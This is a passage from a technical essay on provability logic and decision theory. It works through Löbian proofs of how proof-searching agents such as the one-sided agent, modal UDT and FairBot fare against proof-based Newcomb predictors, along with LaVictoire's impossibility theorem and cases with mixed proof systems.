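p ↔ □(p→□p).

Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □p → □□p, by condition 3.
2. □□p → □(p→□p), because □p implies p→□p, and conditions 1 and 2 carry this implication inside the box.
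3. □(p→□p) → p, by the agent's rule.
4. □p → p, from lines 1 to 3.
5. p, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Suppose there is a proof that the agent one-boxes. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves that the predictor fills the box. If the box is full, one-boxing yields the million, so the agent's search succeeds and the agent one-boxes. Line 4 establishes only that the agent one-boxes if such a proof exists. Löb's theorem then implies that the proof does exist.

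The predictor searches for a proof of p. By line 5 such a proof exists, so the predictor fills the box. By condition 1, PA also proves □p, and therefore p→□p, so the agent's search succeeds too. The agent takes the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

Checking the numbered worlds confirms this. At world 0 every boxed sentence holds, so □(p→□p) holds, and therefore p does too. □p also holds there, so p→□p holds. The only world below world 1 is world 0, where both p and p→□p hold, so the same sentences hold at world 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every higher world. Since p holds at every world, including the lowest, PA itself proves that the agent one-boxes. A simulating predictor would also reward an agent whose one-boxing could be proved only in PA+2, but the strict predictor would not.

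Barasz and colleagues first prove in two lines that FairBot cooperates with itself. They then repeat the argument for two separately named copies, because it is harder to see how the agreement comes about when the two programs are identical. The longer form fits Newcomb's problem better, since the agent and the predictor are different programs. Let b stand for "the box is full". The two programs give two equations, b↔□p and p↔□(p→b). According to *A primer on provability logic*, the fixed point theorem also covers several sentences defined in terms of one another, so this pair has exactly one solution.

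Suppose PA proves both p and b. Then b is true, because p is provable. Since b is provable, p→b is provable too, so p is true. Therefore PA proves □(p∧b)→(p∧b), and by a single use of Löb's theorem it proves p∧b, meaning that the agent one-boxes and the box is full.

Löb's theorem is convenient for proving this result but isn't necessary for the one-sided agent, as a direct calculation (again not a published result) shows. Let t stand for p→□p, the sentence under test, so that the agent's rule is p↔□t.

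1. p → □t, by the agent's rule.
2. □t → □□t, by condition 3.
3. □□t → □p, because □t implies p, and conditions 1 and 2 carry this implication inside the box.
4. p → □p, from lines 1 to 3.

Line 4 is t, so PA proves t, the agent's search succeeds, and the agent one-boxes. The agent one-boxes only after a successful search, and a successful search produces a finite proof that PA can check. PA can therefore prove, from the agent's source code alone, that if the agent one-boxes, then PA proves that it does, which is the condition for a full box. But the obliging player, whose rule is p↔□p, needs a proof of p itself, and p→□p alone doesn't yield one.

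### The charge of circularity

The agent one-boxes because the box is provably full if it does, and the box is full because the agent provably one-boxes. Two FairBots with limited proof searches depend on each other in a similar way, since each needs a proof that the other cooperates before it will cooperate itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that they cooperate if the limit is large enough. The paper also presents the natural objection that nothing gets this started. Neither FairBot's code tells it to take a "leap of faith", so it seems that both must search until they reach the limit and then defect. The mathematician Andrew Critch has reported asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the FairBots would do, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

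A proof search goes through strings of symbols and checks whether each one follows the rules of PA. The result doesn't depend on whether another program has already found the string, so the objection is wrong to picture each program as waiting for the other to move. The five-line derivation, written out in full together with the proof of Löb's theorem, is a string that passes the check. Both programs will find it, whatever order they run in.

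The derivation doesn't assume its conclusion either. Line 4, □p→p, is a theorem about two particular programs and depends on how they are written. It isn't a general assumption that PA can be trusted. For the program `return 2`, PA can't prove □p→p. PA proves ¬p for that program, so a proof of □p→p would give it a proof of ¬□p, and there is no sentence that PA can prove to be unprovable in PA.

The charge is persuasive because failure looks as coherent as success. If both searches failed, the box would be empty, the agent would two-box, and neither program would have broken its own rules. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes the same problem for DupocBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. When DupocBot faces a copy of itself, the sentence it is trying to prove is true only if its own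 search succeeds, so one can't first establish that the sentence is true and then conclude that the search will find a proof. Löb's theorem avoids this problem by supplying the proof directly. For the one-sided agent, the searches can't both fail, because that would require PA not to prove p→□p, and PA does prove it.

The same reasoning works without circularity. *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* gives the example of an infinite sequence of sentences, each equivalent to the provability of the next. PA proves all of them. Let R be the claim that every sentence in the sequence is true. If R is provable, then each sentence's successor is provable, so each sentence is true, and so is R. Thus PA proves □R→R, and by Löb's theorem it proves R. The example describes a family of programs called Procrastination Bots, which cooperate with one another for this reason.

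A more serious worry is that Löb's theorem proves too much. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* considers claims that come true if an agent believes them, such as a person's belief in their own ability to improve. An agent that accepts "if I believe this, it is true" must eventually believe the claim, by Löb's theorem. The post raises the concern that the many claims of this kind could lead an agent to arbitrary or even contradictory beliefs. It suggests that the agent's real decision is to choose the most useful of these self-fulfilling beliefs.

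Contradictory self-fulfilling beliefs are not a danger for agents that search for proofs in PA. If PA proved both □p→p and □¬p→¬p, Löb's theorem would give it both p and ¬p, so PA can't prove both if it is consistent. The one-sided agent's source code also determines which belief about its action is self-fulfilling. A proof that it one-boxes would make it one-box against the strict predictor. A proof that it two-boxes would also make it one-box, because PA would then prove, spuriously, that one-boxing yields the million. The agent can't choose between self-fulfilling beliefs because its rule has only one solution, but the programmer chooses the rule and can choose a bad one.

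### Other ways to fill the box

The one-sided agent one-boxes against the strict predictor, but it doesn't one-box under every rule for how U() fills the box. The next table gives the payoffs of the two constant programs and the one-sided agent under different rules. The agent's choices in the last three rows follow from Slepnev's formulas. The other entries are worked calculations, not published results.

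| The opaque box is full ... | `return 1` | `return 2` | One-sided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| if PA proves one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| unless PA proves two-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| never | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| if the agent two-boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| always | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the box is always empty, one-boxing can't yield the million, so "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000" is true only if the agent doesn't one-box. The rule becomes p↔□¬p. At world 0, □¬p holds, so p holds. At every higher world, □¬p fails because ¬p fails at world 0, so p fails too. Thus p is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000. The solution is the same if the box is full exactly when the agent two-boxes, because one-boxing still can't yield the million.

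The generous predictor fills the box exactly when ¬□¬p is true. The agent now looks for a proof of p→¬□¬p, and its rule is p↔□(p→¬□¬p).

| World | □¬p | Box full (¬□¬p) | p→¬□¬p | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | false |

At world 0 the boxed right-hand side of the rule holds, so the agent one-boxes. But □¬p also holds there, so the opaque box is empty. The sentence under test is therefore false at world 0, and this makes the agent's proof search fail at every higher world. Once again p is equivalent to □⊥, and the agent two-boxes.

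The generous predictor would leave the box empty if it could prove that the agent two-boxes. But if p is equivalent to □⊥, then ¬p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA can't prove that statement, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the predictor finds no proof of two-boxing and fills the box. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The agent two-boxes because it fails to prove that one-boxing pays, not because it outwits the predictor. To prove that one-boxing pays, PA would have to prove that the predictor finds no proof of two-boxing, and PA can never prove that a statement has no proof in PA. For the same reason, PA can't prove that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor's search fails too. A generous predictor fills the box when its search fails, so the agent profits.

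In the last row of the table, the one-sided agent does worse than `return 2`. If the box is always full, PA can easily prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes and leaves $1,000 behind. FairBot has the same fault. It cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect without being punished. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious defect and fix it with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also proves, in PA+1, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

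In Newcomb's problem, a prudent agent one-boxes only if PA proves that one-boxing yields the million and PA+1 proves that the program `return 2` would find the box empty. If the box is always full, the second search fails, so the agent two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. Against the strict predictor, the second search succeeds because PA+1, unlike PA, proves that the predictor finds no proof about `return 2`. PA can verify that this search succeeds, so the agent's rule reduces to p↔□(p→□p), and the agent gets $1,000,000 as before. In all five rows, the prudent agent gets at least as much as the better of the two constant programs.

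### Agreement on an empty box

The mirrored agent reverses the one-sided agent. It two-boxes if PA proves "if I two-box, I get $1,000", and otherwise one-boxes. This is a poor design for making money, but it shows how much the outcome depends on which action the agent searches for a proof about. Let q stand for "the agent two-boxes".

Against the generous predictor, the box is empty exactly when □q is true. Two-boxing yields $1,000 exactly when the box is empty, so the mirrored agent's rule is

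q ↔ □(q→□q).

This is the one-sided agent's equation with q in place of p, so by the same derivation, PA proves that the mirrored agent two-boxes. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent finds its own proof, takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so the two programs have reached a Löbian agreement on the worse outcome.

The mirrored agent does even worse against the strict predictor, which leaves the box empty if it can't prove ¬q. The agent's rule is then q↔□(q→¬□¬q), which has the same form as the one-sided agent's rule against the generous predictor. So q is equivalent to □⊥, which is false, and the mirrored agent one-boxes. But PA can't prove that it one-boxes, since that would again amount to proving that PA is consistent. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets $0.

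So Löb's theorem doesn't itself favour full boxes. In a footnote on FairBot, Barasz and colleagues explain that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent at first, and that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and otherwise defects. Similarly, the strict predictor needs a proof to fill the box, the one-sided agent needs a proof to one-box, and each proof supports the other. In a discussion of proof-searching predictors, Slepnev remarked that an agent must search only for one-sided proofs to reach this kind of agreement. An agent that also looks for proofs about what two-boxing yields follows a different rule, and the step from □p to p may no longer be valid.

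### Whether a provable "if" is a guide to action

The one-sided agent gets $1,000,000 because PA proves the implication "if I one-box, I get $1,000,000". But once PA has proved that the agent one-boxes, it also proves "if I two-box, I get $X" for every amount X. Philosophers disagree about what the agent would have got if it had taken both boxes, and these spurious implications don't help answer that question.

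One answer to what would have happened if the agent had two-boxed is that the box would still have been full, since □p is a theorem of arithmetic and no choice can change it, and the agent would have got $1,001,000. Another is that a program that two-boxes would have had different source code, so the predictor would have found no proof that it one-boxes, and the agent would have got $1,000. Two-boxers will prefer the first answer and one-boxers the second. PA proves both implications, so proving them doesn't help us choose between the answers.

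Soares and Fallenstein use the philosophers' term "counterpossible" for this sort of question, about what would follow from something logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem to make sense. For example, computer scientists can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. That description would still seem right after someone proved that P does not equal NP. Logical implication can't separate the sensible consequences of a false premise from the absurd ones, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that it is the right way to formalise this reasoning. They also expect trouble when other agents in the environment search for proofs about what the agent will do, as a proof predictor does.

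An alternative is to represent the agent's algorithm as a node in a diagram. To evaluate an action, one sets the node to that action and traces the effects on the rest of the diagram. This would give two-boxing a definite consequence, but someone would first have to draw a diagram showing which parts of the world run the agent's algorithm, even in another programming language. The diagram would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects other algorithms, and nobody has supplied one. For a predictor that searches for proofs, the rule would have to specify what happens to a theorem about the agent's action when the agent does the opposite.

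Proof search avoids the first difficulty. In the discussion under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the researcher Abram Demski says one advantage is that nobody has to locate the agent within the universe, because the agent automatically treats any provably equivalent program as a copy of itself. But he would not call the relation between action and outcome "logical causality", as Slepnev does, because he thinks the name suggests that the method can reason about arbitrary mathematical suppositions, such as π equalling 3, when it covers only suppositions about the agent's own actions.

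This dispute doesn't affect the million that the one-sided agent wins. When its search succeeds, the agent takes the action, so the premise of the implication is true and a sound theory can't be wrong about the outcome. A provable implication can mislead the agent only about an action it then rejects. This happens in the troll bridge problem, which Demski has written about at length. An agent would gain by crossing a bridge, but a troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

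In a simplified version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly if PA is inconsistent, and a one-sided agent crosses if PA proves "if I cross, the bridge holds". If c stands for "the agent crosses", the rule is c↔□(c→¬□⊥). At world 0, c is true and ¬□⊥ is false, so c→¬□⊥ fails there and c is false at every higher world. So c is equivalent to □⊥, and the agent doesn't cross. PA also proves that if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge. This implication is true because the agent doesn't cross. But PA is consistent, so the bridge would have held whatever the agent did, and the implication is worthless as advice about crossing.

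*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents the difficulty as a dilemma for an agent that is shown a proof that it will take a certain action. An agent disposed to go along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent disposed to defy them is vulnerable to troll bridge problems. The one-sided agent goes along with some proofs and defies others. It goes along with a proof that it one-boxes when it faces the strict predictor, but a proof that it two-boxes would make it one-box in any universe. It would also cross the bridge if PA proved that it stays.

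One proposed remedy is to have the agent take every action with some probability, so that it never has to reason about an action it certainly won't take. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the agent must really explore at random and be unable to predict when it will do so, because an agent that is merely uncertain about what it will do can still have badly wrong expectations about the actions it doesn't take. *Embedded Agency* suggests having the agent switch to a different action whenever it is too sure of its choice, which is close to the chicken rule. Against a strict proof predictor, this remedy would leave the box empty, because a sound theory can't prove that the agent one-boxes if there is any chance that it will two-box.

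## Why the full search of modal UDT defeats the Löbian proof

The one-sided agent gets $1,000,000 by searching for a proof that one-boxing yields that amount, and modal UDT includes the same search. But modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, so it first looks for proofs that one-boxing or two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Those earlier searches cost it the million against the strict predictor, which fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes.

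Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found this result with a computer program that Barasz and colleagues had used to check their work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A primer on provability logic* had left open whether its techniques would carry over to UDT. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to the program with only a few lines of code and ran it on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs in PA. In the program's output, modal UDT takes its default action, the one it falls back on when every search fails.

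Fallenstein and Soares had earlier proved a different result on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted it, they rechecked the proof and found a bug. Their corrected hand proof shows that the agent takes its default action. They had written the code quickly and did not guarantee that it was correct, but the numbered worlds confirm the result for an agent that tests one-boxing before two-boxing. If the agent tests two-boxing first, its default does not matter.

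### What a proof of one-boxing would lead to

Suppose PA proved that modal UDT one-boxes. PA would then also prove, spuriously, that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. Modal UDT searches for that proof first or second, since the only search that can come before it is for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. One-boxing never yields that sum, so the earlier search could succeed only if PA also proved that the agent doesn't one-box, which is impossible if PA is consistent. The agent would therefore find the spurious proof and take both boxes. But then PA would have proved something false, and PA is sound. So PA doesn't prove that modal UDT one-boxes, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

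As before, p stands for A()=1. The Löbian proof for the one-sided agent went from □p to □(p→□p), and from there to p. The last step fails for modal UDT. It holds for the one-sided agent because that agent one-boxes whenever it can prove that one-boxing yields the million, whereas modal UDT acts on such a proof only if its earlier searches have failed. If □p is true, the earlier search for a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 succeeds, so the agent never searches for a proof that one-boxing yields the million. Instead of □p→p, PA therefore proves that if PA is consistent and proves that the agent one-boxes, then the agent two-boxes.

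PA can't prove that modal UDT two-boxes either. If it could, the agent would find a spurious proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 and would one-box. An agent that tests two-boxing first would also one-box, because the box would be empty and no sound theory could prove that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. So PA can't prove which action modal UDT takes, and the payoff depends on what the predictor does when it finds no proof.

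The generous predictor fills the box unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. The same argument shows that the predictor finds no such proof about modal UDT, so it fills the box. In the numbered worlds, if modal UDT tests one-boxing first, it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and collects that sum. If it tests two-boxing first, every search fails and it takes its default action, which still yields at least $1,000,000. The program `return 2` gets only $1,000 from the generous predictor, so being unpredictable helps an agent here, even though it hurts against the other predictor.

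The searches for $1,001,000 act as a chicken rule, which did no harm when the predictor simulated the agent. Against the strict predictor, they guarantee that the box is empty, because an agent that acts against every proof about its own action can't provably one-box.

### The eight tests

We have explained why the box is empty but not what the agent does. With four payoffs and two actions, modal UDT has eight implications to test. The next table lists them in the order an agent uses if it tests one-boxing first, and shows whether each is true at the first four worlds. The calculation is unpublished.

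| Implication under test | Equivalent to | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | ¬p | false | true | true | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | ¬p→□p | true | true | false | true |
| One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | p→□p | true | true | true | false |
| Two-boxing yields $1,000,000 | p | true | false | false | true |
| One-boxing yields $1,000 | ¬p | false | true | true | false |
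| Two-boxing yields $1,000 | □p→p | true | false | true | true |
| One-boxing yields $0 | p→¬□p | false | true | true | true |
| Two-boxing yields $0 | p | true | false | false | true |

A search succeeds at a world if the implication is true at every lower world, and the agent acts on the first search that succeeds. The table therefore has to be filled in from left to right, one world at a time:

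| World | First search to succeed | Action | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 1 | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | 2 | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One-boxing yields $1,000,000 | 1 | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

At world 0, every search succeeds, so the agent acts on the first one and one-boxes. World 0 is the only world below world 1, so at world 1 there is no proof that the agent doesn't one-box. There is a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes. The box is still full, because □p at world 1 depends only on world 0.

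At world 2, the agent two-boxes again for the same reason. The box is now empty, because the agent two-boxes at world 1 and so PA no longer proves that it one-boxes. The implication that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 is therefore false at world 2, and the search for a proof of it fails from world 3 on.

At world 3, the agent reaches the search that wins the one-sided agent $1,000,000. The implication "one-boxing yields $1,000,000" is true at all three lower worlds, so the search succeeds and the agent one-boxes. But the box has been empty since world 2, so the agent gets nothing, and its one-boxing makes the implication false. The one-sided agent avoids this because it one-boxes at every world, so □p never fails.

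By now every row of the first table contains at least one "false". A search that fails at one world fails at all higher worlds, so from world 4 on all eight searches fail and the agent takes its default action. The agent really does take that action, because whatever holds at every world from some point on is true of it. This result also agrees with Fallenstein and Soares's program.

### How the agent ends up with $1,000 or nothing

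Modal UDT gets the visible $1,000 if it defaults to two-boxing and nothing if it defaults to one-boxing, because the other box is empty. The version by Soares and Fallenstein defaults to the first action on its list, here one-boxing, so it gets $0. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* defaults to the last action, so it would get $1,000.

An agent that tests two-boxing first gets $0 whatever its default. It two-boxes at worlds 0 and 1 and one-boxes at every later world. From world 3 on, its first seven searches fail, and it one-boxes because the eighth finds a proof that one-boxing yields $0.

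The proof is sound. PA proves that if PA were inconsistent, this agent's first search would succeed and it would two-box. A proof in PA that the agent one-boxes would therefore yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, and the agent would two-box. So if the agent does one-box, PA doesn't prove that it does, and the box is empty. The agent acts on this result and one-boxes because it can prove nothing about two-boxing, and modal UDT prefers a proven $0 to an unproven $1,000.

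Löb's theorem, which lets the one-sided agent find its proof, also prevents modal UDT from proving "if I two-box, I get $1,000". Two-boxing yields $1,000 if the box is empty and $1,001,000 if it is full, so this statement amounts to "if PA proves that I one-box, then I one-box", or □p→p. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p→p only if it proves p. Any agent that can prove that two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 therefore provably one-boxes.

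If the agent looks for guaranteed minimum payoffs instead of exact ones, the outcome no longer depends on the default or the order of the actions. The agent tests whether an action yields at least $1,001,000, then at least $1,000,000, and so on. PA easily proves that two-boxing yields at least $1,000, because the visible box contains that amount. In the numbered worlds, this agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 in either order. The $0 payoffs therefore come from requiring exact predictions, but the agent still misses the million without that requirement.

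### The search for a payoff that no agent can get

Modal UDT fails to get the $1,000,000 because it first searches for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, a payoff that no program can get from the strict predictor. If we delete $1,001,000 from its list of payoffs and have it test one-boxing first, it starts by searching for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. That search succeeds at world 0 and every later world, as it does for the one-sided agent. PA therefore proves that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

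The agent can't delete the $1,001,000 payoff for itself by proving in PA that the payoff is impossible. To get that payoff, it would have to two-box although PA proves that it one-boxes. To rule that out, PA would have to prove □p→p, where p is the statement that the agent one-boxes, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove p. So PA can exclude the payoff only for agents that provably one-box, and modal UDT isn't one of them because it looks for the payoff. The programmer can safely delete the payoff, but only by relying on the soundness of PA, which PA itself can't prove.

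Dropping the payoff isn't enough if the agent tests two-boxing first. The clearest example is a version with only two outcomes, "at least $1,000,000" and "less". The agent no longer cares about the extra $1,000, and it gets the better outcome exactly when the box is full, whichever action it takes.

If modal UDT tests one-boxing first, it starts by searching for a proof of p→□p and one-boxes if it finds one. PA therefore proves □(p→□p)→p. The Löbian derivation used no other fact about the one-sided agent, so it also shows that this agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

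If the agent tests two-boxing first, it starts by looking for a proof of ¬p→□p. A proof that the agent one-boxes would yield a spurious proof of this implication, and the agent would then two-box. So there is no proof that it one-boxes, and the box stays empty. The agent's actions are again 2, 2, 1, 1, and so on, and it gets $0.

The next table collects these results. The entries are worked calculations.

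| What the agent searches for | One-boxing tested first | Two-boxing tested first |
|---|---|---|
| All four exact payoffs | $1,000 or $0, depending on the default | $0 |
| Guaranteed minimums, starting at $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Exact payoffs without $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| "At least $1,000,000", then "less" | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In all eight cases, an agent that runs through a list of such tests gets the million from the strict predictor if and only if it tests whether one-boxing yields the million before it tests anything about two-boxing.

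To see that this is necessary, suppose the agent gets the million. Then PA proves that it one-boxes, so every search for a proof about two-boxing succeeds spuriously. If one of these searches were the first to succeed, the agent would two-box, so some search about one-boxing must succeed before any of them. Since PA is sound, the payoff in the implication that this search finds must be the agent's actual payoff, the million.

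The condition is also sufficient. If all the tests up to and including the one for the million are about one-boxing, the agent one-boxes if any of them succeeds. PA therefore proves □(p→□p)→p, and the Löbian derivation follows. The one-sided agent meets the condition trivially, since it has no tests about two-boxing.

Modal UDT fails because its search for $1,001,000 makes it check two-boxing before it has checked whether one-boxing yields the million. An agent that ignores the extra $1,000 also fails if it checks two-boxing first, so desire for that money is not the cause. Any agent that works strictly from the best payoff to the worst will check in this order if its list contains a payoff above the million.

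### LaVictoire's theorem

One might hope for a cleverer modal agent that always puts its searches in the right order. Patrick LaVictoire, who worked out the example with Marcello Herreshoff, showed that no such agent exists. Consider two problems with the same two actions and only two outcomes, good and bad:

- In problem 1, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
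- In problem 2, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 2.

Problem 1 is the two-outcome version of Newcomb's problem with the strict predictor, and problem 2 is its mirror image. The program `return 1` gets the good outcome in problem 1, and `return 2` gets it in problem 2. By the theorem, no modal agent gets the good outcome in both. A modal agent here is any agent whose action depends only on which of its proof searches succeed.

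The proof considers only world 0. Every search succeeds there, whatever the agent is looking for, so the agent's action at world 0 depends on its own rule and not on the problem. Modal UDT, for example, acts on its first search and takes whichever action it tests first. If an agent takes action 1 at world 0, it does so in problem 2 as well. PA proves only what holds at every world, so it can't prove that the agent takes action 2, and the outcome in problem 2 is bad. If the agent takes action 2 at world 0, it fails in problem 1 for the same reason.

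LaVictoire's version of the argument works directly in PA. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, all the agent's searches succeed and the agent takes the same action in both problems. If the agent got the good outcome in both, PA would also prove that the agent takes action 1 in problem 1 and action 2 in problem 2. PA would then prove its own consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

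The theorem is more negative than the earlier result about problems that target a particular agent. There, modal UDT with a stronger theory could replace the targeted agent and get the best payoff. Here, giving the agent extra consistency axioms doesn't help, because a search in PA+n succeeds at world 0 too. The theorem requires that both problems depend on what PA can prove about the agent. If they rewarded the agent's actions instead, modal UDT would get the good outcome in both.

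Barasz and colleagues describe a related obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K. It cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The consistency condition makes it defect at worlds 0 to K, where it behaves exactly like DefectBot, which always defects. An agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every world from some point on. If K is past that point, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at world K, so WaitFairBot finds no proof of cooperation at any higher world. Barasz and colleagues conclude that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough.

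An agent that isn't modal can escape LaVictoire's theorem. A program can compare the text of U() with the text of problem 2, return 2 if they match, and return 1 otherwise. PA can carry out the comparison, so it proves that the program takes action 1 in problem 1 and action 2 in problem 2, and the program gets the good outcome in both.

The text-comparing program is brittle in the same way as CliqueBot, an older program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that someone has rewritten in a logically equivalent form. Similarly, a trivial change to the text of problem 2 would make the text-comparing program return 1 and lose. By contrast, Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents act the same way toward opponents that provably behave alike.

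### Whether the agent or the problem is at fault

The optimality theorem for modal UDT applies only if PA can prove that the action alone determines the payoff, and PA cannot prove this for the strict predictor's problem. A defender of modal UDT can say that the predictor pays agents for being easy to reason about, and that an agent shouldn't be judged by such payments.

An environment that may react to more than an agent's action can punish any agent. Barasz and colleagues point out that, for any program X, some opponent cooperates with every program except X. Even among modal agents, if two ever behave differently, some modal opponent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program exactly if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. An agent can therefore do well against TrollBot only if it provably cooperates with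 an opponent that always defects. They think one shouldn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal criterion that separates such opponents from reasonable ones.

The strict predictor seems much more reasonable than TrollBot. Like the predictor in Newcomb's story, it tries to determine whether the player will one-box in this very problem, and it does so by reasoning about the player's source code. Its prediction doesn't depend on the programming language or on what the agent does in other games. LaVictoire called his two problems "very straightforward", and he was unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for an agent that fails on them, since updateless decision theory is supposed to handle predictions well.

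LaVictoire's theorem doesn't excuse modal UDT's failure either. It forces every modal agent to lose one of the two problems, but it leaves each agent free to win the other. If we use Newcomb's payoffs in both problems, modal UDT that tests one-boxing first wins neither. It fails against the strict predictor, and it also fails against the mirrored predictor, which fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent two-boxes. A proof of two-boxing would make its very first search succeed, and it would one-box. The one-sided agent at least gets the million from the strict predictor. (Modal UDT that tests two-boxing first does better in the mirrored problem, where it provably two-boxes and gets $1,001,000.)

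An example of Fallenstein's suggests that the trouble isn't limited to unfair problems. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays nothing. This exception never affects an agent that takes action 1, because PA is sound and so can't prove that such an agent doesn't take it. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10, and every agent that takes action 2 gets $5. The payoff depends only on the action, although PA can't prove that it does.

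Modal UDT takes action 2. If it tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 at world 0 and action 2 at every higher world. At world 0, everything is provable, including that the agent doesn't take action 1, so action 1 yields nothing there. Because the agent takes action 1 only at world 0, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets nothing. Fallenstein derived the same conclusion from Löb's theorem.

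This implication misleads the agent even though it isn't spurious in the usual sense, since PA doesn't prove that the agent rejects action 1. In PA, the agent can take action 1 only if there is a proof that it won't, and the exception then applies. The chicken-like behaviour that protects modal UDT from spurious proofs creates this situation, which makes action 1 look worthless.

So the failure is partly due to how the agent judges actions. It goes by what PA can prove follows from an action, which can differ from what the action would bring when the payoff depends on proofs about the agent. Against the strict predictor, however, the payoff does depend on more than the action, and taking only the opaque box wouldn't help modal UDT as long as PA can't prove that it does so. In Fallenstein's example, taking action 1 would have been enough, and the proof that modal UDT fails to take it applies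 only when the agent searches in PA itself, not in a stronger theory.

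## What happens when agent and predictor use different proof systems

So far, the agent and predictor have both searched for proofs in PA, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require them to use the same axioms. If the one-sided agent's million depended on a shared theory, the Löbian proof would matter only for pairs of programs that had one. If modal UDT failed only because its theory was too weak, adding a few axioms might let it succeed. To test these possibilities, we keep both searches unlimited in length and change only the axioms.

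### The Löbian proof with two theories

Let the one-sided agent search in a theory S and the strict predictor in a theory T. The box is full exactly when T proves that the agent one-boxes, so the agent's rule becomes

p ↔ □_S(p→□_T p).

We assume that S and T both contain PA and that each has a computable list of axioms, meaning that a program could print the axioms one after another. Either theory may have axioms that the other lacks. The derivation for a single theory then needs only new subscripts, and each of these lines is a theorem of PA:

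1. □_T p → □_S □_T p, because S can verify any proof in T that exists.
2. □_S □_T p → □_S(p→□_T p), because □_T p implies p→□_T p.
3. □_S(p→□_T p) → p, by the agent's rule.
4. □_T p → p, from lines 1 to 3.

Since T contains PA, T proves line 4 too. Löb's theorem holds for any theory containing PA, so T proves p. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box. S can verify that proof, so S proves □_T p, and therefore p→□_T p. The agent's search succeeds, so the agent takes the opaque box and gets $1,000,000.

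Only line 1 connects the two theories, and it doesn't require S to contain the axioms of T. If T uses an axiom that S lacks, S may be unable to prove p itself, but it can still prove that a given string is a valid proof of p in T. That is enough for the agent, because the contents of the box depend on whether such a proof exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a principle like line 1 among the axioms of GLP, a logic with an infinite series of boxes for increasingly strong kinds of provability. In GLP the principle holds only if the verifying kind of provability is at least as strong as the kind it verifies. The stronger kinds rely on axioms that take infinitely many ordinary proofs to justify, so a weaker theory can't always check their proofs. Proofs in S and T are ordinary and finite, so each theory can check the other's proofs, whichever is stronger.

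The extra axioms are not needed to prove p. T proves p, and PA can verify that proof, so PA proves □_T p. Together with line 4, this gives a proof of p in PA itself. Every predictor whose theory contains PA will therefore fill the box for this agent.

The shorter calculation that avoids Löb's theorem also carries over, because T can verify whatever proof the agent finds in S.

Barasz and colleagues make the same point about FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if both systems contain a common core strong enough for the Löbian argument. The systems may even contradict each other. In their example, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate because the proof uses neither axiom.

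### PA against PA+1

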